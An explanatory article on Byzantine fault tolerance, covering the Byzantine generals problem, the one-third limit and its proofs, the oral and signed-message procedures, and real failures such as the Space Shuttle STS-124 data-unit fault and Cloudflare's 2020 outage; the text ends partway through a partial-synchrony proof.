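# Byzantine fault tolerance and the assumption that failures are independent

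## What is a Byzantine fault, and what does tolerating one mean?

Byzantine fault tolerance is the ability of a group of computers to act as one reliable machine even when some of them behave arbitrarily. A faulty member may stop, give wrong answers, or send different answers to different peers, and it may coordinate with other faulty members. The subject grew out of work on highly reliable computers, including flight computers, in the late 1970s. Its best-known result is that members exchanging unsigned messages can be sure of reaching agreement only if fewer than a third of them are faulty. Some aircraft, spacecraft and blockchains now use Byzantine fault-tolerant protocols, and some researchers have proposed them for groups of AI models that check one another.

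The limit concerns how many members are faulty, but it does not establish how likely that number is to stay below a third. Designers have usually addressed this by assuming that members fail independently.

### Why systems replicate work, and how the copies fail

A service that runs on a single computer is only as reliable as that computer. The usual remedy, described in Schneider's *Implementing Fault-Tolerant Services Using the State Machine Approach* (1990), is to run copies of one program on several machines, start them in the same state and give them the same requests in the same order. If the program's output depends only on that sequence of requests, every healthy copy produces the same output, and the system can combine the outputs into one. Each machine is called a node, or replica, and n is the number of nodes.

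Schneider defines a node as faulty once its behaviour no longer fits its specification. In a crash fault, the node stops and sends nothing more, while in a Byzantine fault it may do anything, including sending contradictory messages to different nodes and colluding with other faulty nodes. Because that includes stopping, a system that survives Byzantine faults also survives crashes. A Byzantine fault need not be deliberate. Course slides from the University of Utah list software bugs and hardware failures as causes, alongside attacks by hackers.

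The letter f stands for the largest number of faulty nodes that a system is built to tolerate. An f-fault-tolerant system is guaranteed to meet its specification as long as no more than f nodes become faulty during the period of interest. With more than f faults, it may still work, but that isn't guaranteed.

### The generals and their two conditions

Pease, Shostak and Lamport first described the problem in print in April 1980, in *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults*. They worked at SRI International, a research institute in California, where a NASA-sponsored project called SIFT was designing a computer that would use software to tolerate hardware faults. Lamport recalls in a note on the paper that people had generally assumed three processors were enough to tolerate a fault in one of them. The paper showed that a faulty processor can defeat any three-processor scheme by sending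 inconsistent information, and that tolerating one fault requires at least four processors.

*The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) introduced the name two years later. Lamport admits that the main reason for writing this second paper was to name the problem, because he had noticed how much attention a rival puzzle about dining philosophers got from its story. The generals were Albanian at first, but he made them Byzantine after a colleague pointed out that Albanians might read the paper.

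In the story, several divisions of an army are camped around an enemy city, each under its own general. The generals can communicate only by messenger and must settle on a common plan, either to attack or to retreat. Loyal generals follow the agreed procedure, but traitors may do anything.

A majority vote does not solve the problem, because a traitor can send different votes to different generals. Suppose there are nine generals, of whom four loyal ones favour attack, four loyal ones favour retreat, and the ninth is a traitor. He sends "attack" to the first four and "retreat" to the others. Each loyal general correctly counts five votes for his own preference, so the four who favour attack march on the city alone.

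Lamport and colleagues therefore reduced the problem to a single sender. A commanding general sends an order to his lieutenants, and the procedure must satisfy two conditions:

1. All loyal lieutenants obey the same order.
2. If the commander is loyal, that order is the one he sent.

If the commander is a traitor, only the first condition applies, and the loyal lieutenants can obey any order as long as they all obey the same one. To hold a vote, each general in turn plays the commander and uses the procedure to send out his own opinion. The loyal generals then all have the same list of opinions, which records each loyal general's opinion correctly, and they apply the same rule to it. The traitor among the nine can still break the tie. Lamport and colleagues accept this because a few traitors can swing a majority vote only when the loyal generals are almost evenly divided, and then neither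 plan counts as bad.

Later work states three requirements for a group of nodes. *Agreement* means that all non-faulty nodes decide the same value. *Validity* ties the decided value to what non-faulty nodes proposed or sent; a common version requires that if they all propose the same value, they decide that value. *Termination* means that every non-faulty node eventually decides. Without termination, nodes could meet the other two requirements by never deciding anything. In "The Byzantine Generals Problem" (1982), termination is easy to guarantee because the paper assumes that a lieutenant can detect a missing message, in which case he follows a default order to retreat. Termination is much harder to guarantee when messages can be late by an unknown amount.

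Validity links the decision to what the nodes sent, whether or not it is accurate. If a broken radar reports the same nonexistent missile to every computer in a defence system, the computers can satisfy all three conditions and still act on the false report. Lamport and colleagues explain that when an input device is faulty, their solution guarantees only that all the processors use the same input value, so an important reading also needs several separate instruments.

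### Three thresholds

The number of nodes a system needs to tolerate f faults depends on what a faulty node can do and on who combines the answers.

Tolerating f faults takes the fewest nodes, f + 1, when failures are visible. Schneider's *Byzantine Generals in Action* (1984) defines a "fail-stop" processor as one that halts before any error can reach the others, and whose halting the others can detect. Any output is then correct, so one surviving node is enough, and two nodes can tolerate one fault.

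If nodes can give wrong answers, the number needed rises to 2f + 1, assuming that all the nodes worked from the same input and that a trusted voter counts every answer. With f answers wrong, the other f + 1 are still a majority, so tolerating one fault takes three nodes. But a lone voter is one more component that can fail. Schneider's solution is to put the voting where its failure does no further harm. The client that asked for the result can count the answers itself, because a broken client couldn't make proper use of a correct result anyway. On an aircraft, 2f + 1 actuators can push on the same wing flap, so that the flap moves with the majority.

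(The figure 2f + 1 also turns up in Paxos and Raft, two widely used protocols for crash faults. The reason there is different. No node gives wrong answers, but nobody can tell a crashed node from a slow one, so each step waits for a majority.)

The third threshold is 3f + 1. It applies when the nodes have no trusted voter, must agree among themselves through unsigned messages, and may include faulty nodes that send conflicting messages. Tolerating one fault then takes four nodes, because with only three, a node that receives conflicting accounts cannot tell which of the other two is faulty. If the generals can sign their messages, so that nobody can alter an order undetected, Lamport and colleagues show that the commander's problem is solvable with any number of traitors.

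Schneider thinks it prudent for life-critical systems to tolerate Byzantine faults, because a design that assumes failures are well-behaved may collapse if one is not. He holds that the fail-stop assumption suffices for most applications. Whether Byzantine fault tolerance is worth the extra replicas depends partly on whether such faults happen at all.

### Byzantine faults in real machines

Byzantine faults do occur in real systems, and the best-documented case involves the Space Shuttle Discovery. On 13 May 2008, crews were loading its manoeuvring fuel on the launch pad for mission STS-124, which was due to launch at the end of the month. The Shuttle had four main computers, which Sklaroff (1976), writing in IBM's research journal, calls identically programmed. They were meant to survive two failures. According to United Space Alliance (2007), the contractor that ran Shuttle operations,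 a first failure would leave three computers voting, and a two-to-one vote would then expose a second.

NASA's *Test Stories*, a collection of such incidents, describes what happened instead. Computer 4 disagreed with the other three, and three seconds later computer 2 disagreed with all the others. During the troubleshooting that followed, the remaining two split as well, so no two computers agreed, even though none of the four was faulty.

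The fault was a crack in a diode, inside a unit that gathered data and passed it to all four computers over a shared line. The crack made some of the bits in the signal smaller than they should have been. A computer could detect these bits only if its receiver was sensitive enough, and sensitivity varies with manufacture, temperature and supply voltage. As the crack opened and the bits shrank, the computers stopped detecting them one after another, starting with the one whose receiver was least sensitive. Bergin (2008), in *STS-124*, reported at the time that engineers had removed the faulty unit and that the computers had to pass a retest before launch.

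In the terms of the commander's problem, the data unit was the treacherous commander and the computers were the loyal lieutenants. Lamport and colleagues had described almost exactly this fault 26 years earlier, in which some processors read a marginal signal on a shared wire as a 0 and others read it as a 1. Their remedy was for the processors to compare what each had received. The Shuttle's software did have routines for inputs that reached some computers and not others, but NASA concluded that their designers had not built them to handle Byzantine faults correctly. Four computers would have been enough to tolerate this fault, so the Shuttle had the nodes that the theory requires but lacked a correct protocol.

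It was not an isolated case. The same NASA collection describes a laboratory test in which heavy ions bombarded a communication chip meant for cars. The damaged chip sent messages slightly too early or too late, so some nodes accepted them while others rejected them, and the network split into separate groups. *Byzantine Fault Tolerance, from Theory to Reality* (Driscoll, Hall and colleagues, 2003) collects further observations from practice. One series of incidents nearly grounded an entire type of computer-controlled airliner, according to RVS's synopsis of the paper.

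Cloudflare's outage of 2 November 2020 is a more doubtful example, though its engineers published it under the title *A Byzantine failure in the real world* (Lianza and Snook, 2020). Cloudflare carries and protects traffic for websites. A network switch in one of its data centres partly failed for six minutes, dropping some packets and forwarding others. Three servers, or nodes, kept a shared record of the system's state. Node 1 could no longer reach the leader, node 3, but node 2 could reach both. Node 1 kept calling elections and voting for itself, node 2 kept voting for node 3, and meanwhile the record accepted no updates. Two groups of databases could not report that they were healthy, so an automatic routine replaced their main copies, and a defect in the management software then forced a rebuild of all the backups. One group handled logins and could not keep up with the load. Cloudflare's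 control panel and programming interface were impaired for six hours and 33 minutes.

Lianza and Snook called this Byzantine because the servers had conflicting views of which of them were reachable. Other specialists objected, and a postscript to the report records their argument that this was an omission fault, because messages went missing, and that systems can tolerate such faults without Byzantine protocols. By the definitions above, the critics are right, since no node sent contradictory messages to its peers. The outage is better evidence that failures are not always clean crashes. Lianza and Snook also defend choosing a simpler protocol, arguing that a rare, known weakness can be safer than a complex protocol that engineers struggle to implement and debug.

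### Independent and correlated failures

All three thresholds depend on a given value of f. Schneider notes that designers choose this value from statistics on component reliability. Choosing it this way also assumes that failures are independent. Schneider requires servers that "fail independently", relies on physical and electrical isolation to achieve this, and remarks in a footnote that independence is implicit in most of his discussion.

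Two nodes fail independently when the failure of one does not change the probability that the other fails. Suppose each of two nodes fails on one day in 100. If the failures are independent, the probabilities multiply, and both fail on one day in 10,000 (1/100 × 1/100), which makes total failure a hundred times rarer than with a single node.

Now suppose that both nodes run the same program, and that every failure comes from one bug, triggered by an input that both receive. Each node still fails on one day in 100, but they always fail together, so total failure also happens on one day in 100 and the second node adds no protection. These failures are correlated, meaning that the nodes fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent. They are also common-cause failures, because the same bug causes them all.

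Most real cases lie in between. If only a tenth of each node's failures come from a shared cause, such as a common power supply, and the rest are independent, both nodes go down on slightly more than one day in 1,000, about eleven times the rate calculated by assuming independence. Separate power supplies would remove this shared cause, but not a bug in a program that every node runs.

Byzantine fault tolerance theorems allow for collusion among faulty nodes, but not for correlated failures that push the number of faulty nodes past the limit. In a group of seven nodes built to tolerate two Byzantine faults, the two faulty nodes can coordinate however they like, and the other five will still agree. But if one bug makes three of the seven faulty, the guarantee no longer holds, even if those three never coordinate.

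## Why must fewer than a third of the nodes be faulty?

With unsigned messages, no procedure can guarantee both of the commander's conditions if a third or more of the generals may be traitors. Lamport and colleagues give a procedure for unsigned messages that guarantees both conditions when fewer than a third may be traitors. They write m for the number of traitors that a procedure must withstand, the same quantity as f, so the one-third limit is n ≥ 3m + 1.

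They call unsigned messages "oral". The sender controls everything in an oral message, so a general who passes on an order can change it. The messengers themselves are reliable:

- **A1.** Every message that a general sends arrives as he sent it.
- **A2.** The receiver of a message knows who sent it.
- **A3.** The receiver can detect that a message is missing.

Under A1 and A2, a traitor can't tamper with messages between two other generals or send messages under someone else's name. Under A3, he can't block a decision by keeping quiet, because the others then follow the default order to retreat. The limit holds even with these generous assumptions.

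### Three generals and one traitor

A commander sends an order to each of two lieutenants, who then tell each other what they received. At most one of the three is a traitor.

Suppose the commander tells Lieutenant 1 to attack, while Lieutenant 2 reports that the commander told him to retreat. Lieutenant 1 knows that somebody is lying, and there are two possibilities:

- Lieutenant 2 is the traitor. The commander ordered both lieutenants to attack, and Lieutenant 2 is misreporting his order. Lieutenant 1 must obey a loyal commander, so he has to attack.
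- The commander is the traitor. He sent "attack" to one lieutenant and "retreat" to the other, and Lieutenant 2 is truthfully repeating what he heard.

Lieutenant 1 receives the same two messages whether the traitor is Lieutenant 2 or the commander, so he must do the same thing in both cases. He has to attack if Lieutenant 2 is the traitor, so he also attacks if the commander is.

When the commander is the traitor, Lieutenant 2 faces the same problem with the orders reversed. The commander tells him to retreat, and Lieutenant 1 reports an order to attack. He would receive the same messages if a loyal commander had ordered a retreat and Lieutenant 1 were lying, so he has to retreat. Lieutenant 1 attacks while Lieutenant 2 retreats, which breaks the condition that loyal lieutenants obey the same order.

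The lieutenants could try a different rule, such as retreating whenever the reports conflict. But then a single lie from a traitorous lieutenant could make his loyal colleague disobey a loyal commander. *Foundations of Blockchains Lecture #3* (Roughgarden, 2021) describes the difficulty as one of framing, because either of the two nodes that an honest node hears from could be framing the other.

Lamport and colleagues warn readers to be very suspicious of this argument, although its conclusion is correct. They had seen equally plausible "proofs" of false results, and they knew of no area of computer science or mathematics where informal reasoning was more likely to lead to errors. The argument is incomplete because it covers only one exchange of reports. A cleverer procedure might have the lieutenants question each other for many rounds, and nothing so far shows that a traitor could keep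 his story consistent throughout.

### A proof that covers every procedure

Pease and colleagues had already closed this gap in 1980, with a proof that holds even if the processors can exchange messages for unlimited rounds. They divide the processors into three groups, A, B and C, each with at most m members, and construct three complete histories of messages. In the first history, group B is faulty and the members of C hold the value v. In the second, group A is faulty and the members of C hold a different value, v′. In the third, group C is faulty and behaves towards A as in the first history and towards B as in the second. The members of A cannot distinguish the third history from the first, so they record v. The members of B cannot distinguish it from the second, so they record v′. Groups A and B therefore disagree, although neither is faulty in the third history.

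*Easy impossibility proofs for distributed consensus problems* (Fischer, Lynch and Merritt, 1986) gives a shorter argument, which Roughgarden sets out step by step for three nodes. Suppose that a protocol works for a commander A and two lieutenants, B and C, when any one of the three may be faulty. Nothing else is known about the protocol, so the only way to use it in the proof is to run it.

Set up two copies of each node, six machines in all, and connect them in a ring:

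A – B – C′ – A′ – B′ – C – back to A

Each machine's two neighbours fill the other two roles, so it can run the protocol. A receives the order "attack", A′ receives the order "retreat", and all six machines start. They will behave in some way, even though the protocol's designer never intended this arrangement and guaranteed nothing about it.

In a real three-node system, a faulty C could internally run copies of the ring's other four machines (C′, A′, B′ and C) and pass their messages on to A and B. A and B would then receive the same messages as in the ring, so they would behave the same way. In the three-node system, A is a loyal commander who orders "attack", so B must attack. B therefore attacks in the ring as well.

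The same reasoning applies to A′ and C′, with a faulty B running the other four machines. A′ is a loyal commander who orders "retreat", so C′ retreats.

The remaining pair, B and C′, are also neighbours. A faulty commander could run the other four machines, acting as A to B and as A′ to C′. B and C′ are then two loyal lieutenants in a three-node system, so they must obey the same order. But B attacks and C′ retreats. The three requirements contradict one another, so no such protocol exists.

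However many questions the loyal nodes ask, the traitor never has to invent an answer, because it runs honest copies of the protocol and passes on their output.

Letting the nodes toss coins doesn't remove this limit either. In *On the Improbability of Reaching Byzantine Agreements* (1989), Graham and Yao study how often a protocol can succeed when a third of the nodes may be faulty. For three nodes with one fault, the best achievable probability of agreement in one of their two models is (√5 − 1)/2, or about 62%.

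In all these arguments, the harm comes from the traitor's ability to say different things to different people, which computer scientists call equivocation. Jaffe, Moscibroda and Sen (2012), in *On the Price of Equivocation in Byzantine Agreement*, note that a simple majority of healthy processors (n > 2f) is enough if every message goes out on a channel that all the processors hear.

### From three generals to any number

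The result for three generals extends to larger groups. Suppose a procedure let six generals withstand two traitors. Three generals could then use it to withstand one, with each general playing two of the six parts and passing messages between his own two parts himself. A traitor among the three would control two parts, so at most two of the six would misbehave, which the procedure can withstand. The lieutenants played by a loyal general would all settle on the same order, and he would obey it. This would solve the three-general problem, which has no solution, so the six-general procedure cannot exist.

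Lamport and colleagues extend this argument to any group of 3m or fewer generals with m traitors by having each of the three generals play at most m parts. The commander plays the larger group's commander and up to m − 1 of its lieutenants. The argument stops working at 3m + 1 generals, because one of the three must then play at least m + 1 parts. If he is the traitor, the larger group has more traitors than the procedure was built to withstand, so its failure doesn't show that it would fail with m.

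Relaxing the demand for exact agreement doesn't help. Suppose the commander sends an attack time. Loyal lieutenants need only attack within ten minutes of one another and, if the commander is loyal, within ten minutes of the time he sent. Lamport and colleagues show that three generals who could do this despite a traitor among them could also solve the original problem. The commander sends 1:00 to mean "attack" and 2:00 to mean "retreat". A lieutenant who settles on 1:10 or earlier attacks, and one who settles on 1:50 or later retreats. A lieutenant whose time falls in between asks the other lieutenant what he decided and copies him, or retreats if the other is also undecided.

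If the commander is loyal, his lieutenants get times close to the one he sent and obey him at once. If he is a traitor, both lieutenants are loyal and their times are at most ten minutes apart, so one cannot have chosen to attack while the other has chosen to retreat. In both cases they would meet the original conditions. Three generals cannot do that, so they cannot reach approximate agreement either.

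### The oral-message procedure

Agreement becomes possible with 3m + 1 generals. Shostak found the solution for four processors, and Pease extended it to larger groups, as Lamport recalls in his note on the 1980 paper by Pease and colleagues. Most people now learn the simpler version that Lamport and colleagues published in 1982, called OM(m), for "oral messages".

OM(0) is for a group with no traitors. The commander sends his order to every lieutenant, and each lieutenant uses the order he receives, or "retreat" if he receives none.

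For m greater than zero, OM(m) has three steps:

1. The commander sends his order to every lieutenant.
2. Each lieutenant takes the order he received, or "retreat" if none came, and sends it to the other lieutenants by acting as the commander in OM(m − 1).
3. Each lieutenant now has one value for every lieutenant, including himself, and obeys the majority. If there is no majority, he retreats.

With four generals and one traitor, the procedure is OM(1), and in step 2 the lieutenants tell each other what the commander said in a single round of messages.

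Suppose first that Lieutenant 3 is the traitor. The loyal commander orders all three lieutenants to attack. Lieutenants 1 and 2 repeat this truthfully, while Lieutenant 3 tells them both that he was ordered to retreat. Each loyal lieutenant has received "attack" twice and "retreat" once, so both attack, as the commander ordered.

Now suppose the commander is the traitor. He sends "attack" to Lieutenant 1, "retreat" to Lieutenant 2 and nothing to Lieutenant 3, who records the default. All three lieutenants are loyal and repeat these values truthfully, so they have identical lists and reach the same majority.

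| Traitor | Loyal lieutenant | Value from Lieutenant 1 | Value from Lieutenant 2 | Value from Lieutenant 3 | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lieutenant 3 | Lieutenant 1 | attack | attack | retreat | attack |
| Lieutenant 3 | Lieutenant 2 | attack | attack | retreat | attack |
| Commander | Lieutenant 1 | attack | retreat | retreat | retreat |
| Commander | Lieutenant 2 | attack | retreat | retreat | retreat |
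| Commander | Lieutenant 3 | attack | retreat | retreat | retreat |

(A lieutenant's value from himself is the order he received directly.)

The lieutenants don't identify the traitor in either run, and they don't need to. With only two lieutenants, each would hold two values, and one lie could produce a tie.

### Why two traitors need another round

A single round of repetition no longer works when there are two traitors, even in a group of seven. Suppose the commander and Lieutenant 6 are traitors. The commander sends "attack" to Lieutenants 1, 2 and 3, and "retreat" to Lieutenants 4 and 5. When the lieutenants compare orders, Lieutenant 6 tells the first three that his order was to attack and the other two that it was to retreat. Lieutenant 1 counts four values for attack and two for retreat, so he attacks. Lieutenant 4 counts three of each, finds no majority and retreats.

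The loyal lieutenants disagree because Lieutenant 6, like the commander, sent them conflicting values. OM(2) deals with this by checking each lieutenant's report as if it were an order. Lieutenant 6 sends his value as the commander of a smaller OM(1), and the other lieutenants compare what he told them before recording it. The original commander, who is also a traitor, takes no part in this exchange, so it involves six generals and only one traitor. OM(1) can handle that, so the five loyal lieutenants all record the same value for Lieutenant 6. Their lists therefore match, and they reach the same decision.

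The proof for any m works the same way. OM(0) works when there are no traitors. Suppose that OM(m − 1) works, and consider OM(m) with more than 3m generals, at most m of them traitors.

If the commander is a traitor, at most m − 1 of the lieutenants are traitors. There are more than 3m − 1 lieutenants, and therefore more than 3(m − 1), which is enough for OM(m − 1) to work among them. All the loyal lieutenants then record the same value for each lieutenant, so they reach the same majority.

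If the commander is loyal, all m traitors may be lieutenants, which is one more than OM(m − 1) can tolerate. Lamport and colleagues therefore need a separate lemma for this case, that OM(m) delivers a loyal commander's order to every loyal lieutenant if there are at most k traitors and more than 2k + m generals.

The proof of the lemma again starts from OM(0), where a loyal commander's order arrives directly. In OM(m), the loyal commander gives every lieutenant the same order, and each loyal lieutenant passes it on using OM(m − 1). The group and the number of generals the lemma requires both shrink by one, so the lemma still applies and every loyal lieutenant's report arrives correctly. There are also more than 2k lieutenants, so the loyal ones are a majority and their correct reports outnumber any false ones. Setting k equal to m turns 2k + m into 3m, the theorem's bound.

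### What agreement costs

OM(m) takes m + 1 rounds, because an order may pass through m lieutenants after leaving the commander. The number of messages grows much faster than the number of rounds. The commander sends n − 1 messages in the first round, the lieutenants send (n − 1)(n − 2) in the second, and the number keeps multiplying until it reaches (n − 1)(n − 2)…(n − m − 1) in the last.

The smallest group that can withstand one traitor sends 9 messages. The total rises to 156 for two traitors, 3,609 for three, 108,384 for four, and almost four million for five. These totals are for one order from one commander. A vote in which every general distributes his own opinion takes n times as many. Lamport and colleagues point out that generals could combine messages, but they still expect that many would be needed.

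Dolev and Strong avoid this explosion in *Polynomial Algorithms for Multiple Processor Agreement*, which gives procedures, both with and without signatures, in which the number of messages grows only polynomially. They also prove that no procedure can guarantee agreement in fewer than t + 1 rounds, where t is the largest number of faults, whatever information the processors exchange.

That lower bound also holds for crash faults. Decentralized Thoughts (2019), a blog on distributed computing, states that any protocol that withstands t crashes has some run of at least t + 1 rounds, as long as at least two nodes stay healthy. Protocols that use random choices can finish in a constant number of rounds on average, but they still have some long runs.

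### How signatures remove the limit

The impossibility proofs rely on a traitor's ability to misreport what someone else told him. Lamport and colleagues take this ability away by adding a fourth assumption:

- **A4.** Nobody can forge a loyal general's signature or alter his signed message without detection, and anyone can check whether a signature is genuine.

Even with only three generals, signatures let Lieutenant 1 distinguish the two cases he could not tell apart before. If the commander is loyal and ordered an attack, Lieutenant 2 cannot produce a "retreat" order signed by the commander. If Lieutenant 2 does produce one, the commander must have signed two different orders, so the commander is the traitor. Both lieutenants can then see both orders and need only a common rule for choosing between them.

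The signed-message procedure, SM(m), generalises this. Every lieutenant keeps a set of the different orders he has seen with valid signatures.

1. The commander signs his order and sends it to every lieutenant.
2. When a lieutenant receives a properly signed order that is not yet in his set, he adds it. If fewer than m other lieutenants have signed that copy, he adds his own signature and sends it to every lieutenant who has not signed it.
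3. When no more messages can arrive, he applies a fixed rule to his set. If it contains one order, he obeys that order. If it is empty, he retreats. If it contains several, any rule will do, provided that all the lieutenants use the same one.

A loyal commander signs only one order, so each loyal lieutenant ends up with only that order and obeys it, no matter how many of the other lieutenants are traitors.

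Aspnes notes in a chapter on agreement that even if nobody can fake a signature, a faulty process can withhold a signed value until the last round and then show it to only some of the others. Suppose four generals use SM(1), and the commander and Lieutenant 3 are traitors. The commander signs "attack" for Lieutenants 1 and 2, and "retreat" for Lieutenant 3, who shows it only to Lieutenant 1. Under SM(1), Lieutenant 1 does not pass the "retreat" order on, so the two loyal lieutenants hold different sets of orders and may act differently.

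SM(2) allows another round, in which Lieutenant 1 signs the late order and sends it to Lieutenant 2. In general, an order that a loyal lieutenant doesn't have to pass on already carries the signatures of m lieutenants. The commander is one of the m traitors, so at most m − 1 of those lieutenants are traitors, and at least one is loyal. When that loyal lieutenant first received the order, he sent it to everyone who had not yet signed it. All the loyal lieutenants therefore finish with the same set.

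This reasoning doesn't depend on how n compares with m, so it works for any number of traitors, although the problem is trivial unless at least two generals are loyal. Another post on Decentralized Thoughts (2019) describes a later protocol by Dolev and Strong that tolerates as many traitors and still takes t + 1 rounds, while communication grows only in proportion to n²t.

The ring proof also fails when every node signs its messages. Roughgarden considers a faulty commander trying to run the other four machines in this case. The commander has its own private key, so it can run both copies of itself, but not the copies of B and C, because it doesn't have their private keys. The loyal nodes must know one another's public keys before they start, however, or they couldn't check signatures.

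Lamport's note on the 1980 paper gives a different figure for signed messages, 2f + 1 nodes, and *Synchronous Byzantine Agreement with Expected O(1) Rounds* likewise treats 2f + 1 as optimal. SM(m) distributes one commander's order, and a signature is enough to show what he ordered. The 2f + 1 figure applies when every node proposes a value and the healthy nodes must decide on a value if they all propose it. Suppose half the nodes propose 0 and the other half propose 1. If the second half is faulty but still follows the protocol, the first half must decide 0. If the first half is faulty in the same way, the second must decide 1. If all the nodes are healthy, each half receives the same messages as before, so the first half decides 0 and the second decides 1. Signatures can't prevent this because nobody has forged anything, so the healthy nodes have to be a majority.

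### What the assumptions require of real machines

In SM(m), a lieutenant waits until no more messages can arrive. This step depends on A3, and therefore on time limits. Lamport and colleagues assume that producing and delivering a message takes at most a known time μ, and that the clocks of any two healthy processors differ by at most τ. If the commander starts at time T₀, a lieutenant must wait for a message with k signatures until his own clock reads T₀ + k(μ + τ). Any later arrival is due to a faulty processor, and he can ignore it.

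Signatures therefore remove the one-third limit only if message delays have a known bound. *Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony* likewise states that processors using signatures can tolerate any number of Byzantine faults if the bounds on message delay and on the processors' relative speeds are known in advance, so that designers can build them into the protocol. According to Lamport and colleagues, keeping the clocks close together is as hard as the generals' problem, because a faulty clock can show different times to different processors.

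A1 is also a stronger assumption than it looks. In OM(m), a processor that stops hearing from another cannot tell whether that processor or the line between them has failed, so a broken line counts towards the m faults. With exactly 3m + 1 processors, OM(m) also needs a direct line between every pair. Signed messages can travel by any route, so SM needs only enough working lines for the healthy processors to reach one another through healthy intermediaries, although long routes add rounds. Signatures also make A2 unnecessary, since a processor cannot impersonate another without forging its signature.

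Assumption A4, that signatures cannot be forged, is easier to meet when faults are random breakdowns rather than the work of an intelligent attacker. A signature then only has to be something a broken processor is unlikely to produce by chance. Lamport and colleagues suggest multiplying the message, written as a number, by a secret odd number and keeping the remainder after division by P, where P is a large power of two. With P = 16 and a secret multiplier of 3, the message 5 has the signature 15. To check it, a receiver multiplies 15 by 11, which undoes the multiplication by 3. The result is 165, which leaves the original message, 5, as the remainder after division by 16. A real system would use a far larger P, because a processor without the multiplier has a 1 in P chance of producing the right signature.

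Lamport complains in his note that most people took "signature" to mean the cryptographic kind, which takes a lot of computation, and so built systems with 3f + 1 processors where 2f + 1 would have been enough. Real cryptography is necessary only against an intelligent attacker.

### A theorem without probabilities

The theorems for OM and SM contain no probabilities. The only one in this account is the chance of guessing a signature, which concerns how an engineer meets A4. The theorem for OM(m) is that both conditions hold if there are more than 3m generals and at most m are traitors, regardless of which generals are traitors or what they do. Pease and colleagues left agreement "under various probabilistic assumptions" for later work.

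Lamport and colleagues explicitly allow for collusion in assumption A4, which protects only the signatures of loyal generals. Traitors may forge one another's signatures, and the proof of SM(m) still holds.

More than m faults can defeat the procedure even if every fault is a crash. In the run of OM(1) with four generals, one traitorous lieutenant could not stop the others from obeying a loyal commander, whatever he told them. Suppose instead that Lieutenants 2 and 3 have crashed and send nothing. The loyal commander orders an attack. Lieutenant 1 records "attack" for himself and the default, "retreat", for each of the other two. The majority is for retreat, so he disobeys the order.

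## How do working systems agree when messages can be late?

OM and SM both depend on a known time after which no more messages can arrive. On the internet, nobody can name such a time, because congestion or an attack can delay a message indefinitely. Castro and Liskov (1999), in *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance*, explain how an attacker could defeat earlier systems that set a deadline anyway, by delaying healthy nodes until the rest of the group classed them as faulty and expelled them. Delaying a healthy node is generally easier than taking control of one.

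Many working systems therefore use protocols in which late messages can delay a decision but can't make two healthy nodes decide differently. These protocols also need at least 3f + 1 nodes, even with signatures.

### One possible crash can block a decision

Fischer, Lynch and Paterson, in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (1985), proved that if message delays have no bound, no deterministic protocol (one that makes no random choices) can guarantee a decision when even one node may crash. This holds even if the network delivers every message correctly and exactly once, no node sends false messages, and only one node eventually has to decide. Because delays have no bound and the nodes have no synchronised clocks, they cannot tell a crashed node from a slow one.

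Each node starts with a 0 or a 1. The state of the whole system is "open" if it could still lead to either decision, and "settled" if only one decision remains possible. The proof shows that the system can start in an open state and stay in one forever.

Suppose every starting state were settled. Changing the nodes' values one at a time can turn a state that leads to 0 into one that leads to 1, so at some step, changing a single node's value must change the outcome. But if that node crashes before it sends anything, the others will behave identically whichever value it held and reach the same decision. This is a contradiction, so at least one starting state is open.

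Now suppose that the system is in an open state and a message is waiting for node p. If delivering it always settled the outcome, there would be some moment at which delivering it immediately led to 0, while delivering it one step later led to 1. There are two possibilities for that one step:

- Another node takes it. The two steps then don't affect each other, so the system ends up in the same state whichever comes first, and the outcomes can't differ.
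- Node p takes it. The outcome then depends entirely on what p does next, and p may go silent. The others have to decide without it in case it has crashed. But if p was only slow, it can still wake up and take its steps in either order, so both outcomes are still possible after the others have decided.

Both cases lead to a contradiction, so there is always a way to deliver the waiting message, perhaps after some others, that leaves the outcome open. Repeating this for every message produces an endless run in which all messages arrive, no node crashes and no node decides. This can happen because the other nodes must allow for the possibility that p has crashed, so they can't simply wait for it.

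Fischer and colleagues did not rule out agreement in practice. They gave a protocol that always reaches a decision if a majority of nodes are running at the start and none stops afterwards. For the general case, they suggested more realistic assumptions about timing, or a weaker requirement, such as reaching a decision with probability 1.

### Partial synchrony

Working systems usually get around this result with a timing assumption that Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer set out in *Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony* (1988). A partially synchronous network has a limit on message delays. In one version, the limit always holds but nobody knows what it is. In the other, the limit is known but holds only after some unknown moment, called the global stabilisation time. Before then, messages may arrive late or not at all.

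When the limit on message delay is unknown, the protocols make each round longer than the one before, so that the rounds eventually outlast the real delay. A fixed guess at the limit would not work, because if it were too low, every healthy node could soon look faulty.

Dwork and colleagues distinguish safety, which combines agreement and validity, from termination. They require termination only if the network eventually settles down, but they require safety however the network behaves. A protocol that works whenever the network eventually settles down must also be safe when it never does. Any safety violation would happen at some particular moment, and the network could still settle down afterwards, so the protocol would have failed in a run that its guarantee covers.

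The network needs to behave well only long enough for the nodes to finish. The paper won the 2007 Dijkstra Prize, and DISC, a distributed computing conference, credited it in the citation with giving practitioners "the right tool for building fault tolerant systems".

### Counting replies

The one-third limit returns here through simple counting. A node that consults the group can wait for only n − f replies, including its own, because the other f nodes may have crashed. But those f nodes may be healthy and merely slow, in which case all the faulty nodes are among the ones that replied. That leaves n − 2f healthy replies, which must outnumber up to f false ones:

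n − 2f > f, and therefore n > 3f

The group has to allow for f nodes twice, once because they may be silent and again because a different f may be lying.

Protocols apply this count through quorums, which are sets of nodes large enough to approve a step. With n = 3f + 1, a quorum is any 2f + 1 nodes. The healthy nodes can always form a quorum on their own, so faulty nodes can't block progress by not responding. Two quorums have 4f + 2 members in total, counting shared nodes twice, but there are only 3f + 1 nodes, so at least f + 1 nodes belong to both. At most f of these are faulty, so any two quorums share at least one healthy node.

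With four nodes, for example, any two groups of three have at least two members in common, and only one of those can be faulty. Two conflicting proposals therefore cannot both win a quorum if healthy nodes never approve both.

### Why signatures don't help here

Under partial synchrony, agreement takes 3f + 1 nodes with or without signatures. Dwork and colleagues prove this by dividing the nodes into three groups, P, Q and R, with at most f nodes in each, and comparing three situations:

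1. Every node proposes 0, and group R has crashed. P and Q can't wait for R, so they decide 0.
2. Every node proposes 1, and group P has crashed. Q and R decide 1.
3. P proposes 0, R proposes 1, and Q is faulty. Q treats P as it did in the first situation and R as it did in the second, and all messages between P and R are late.

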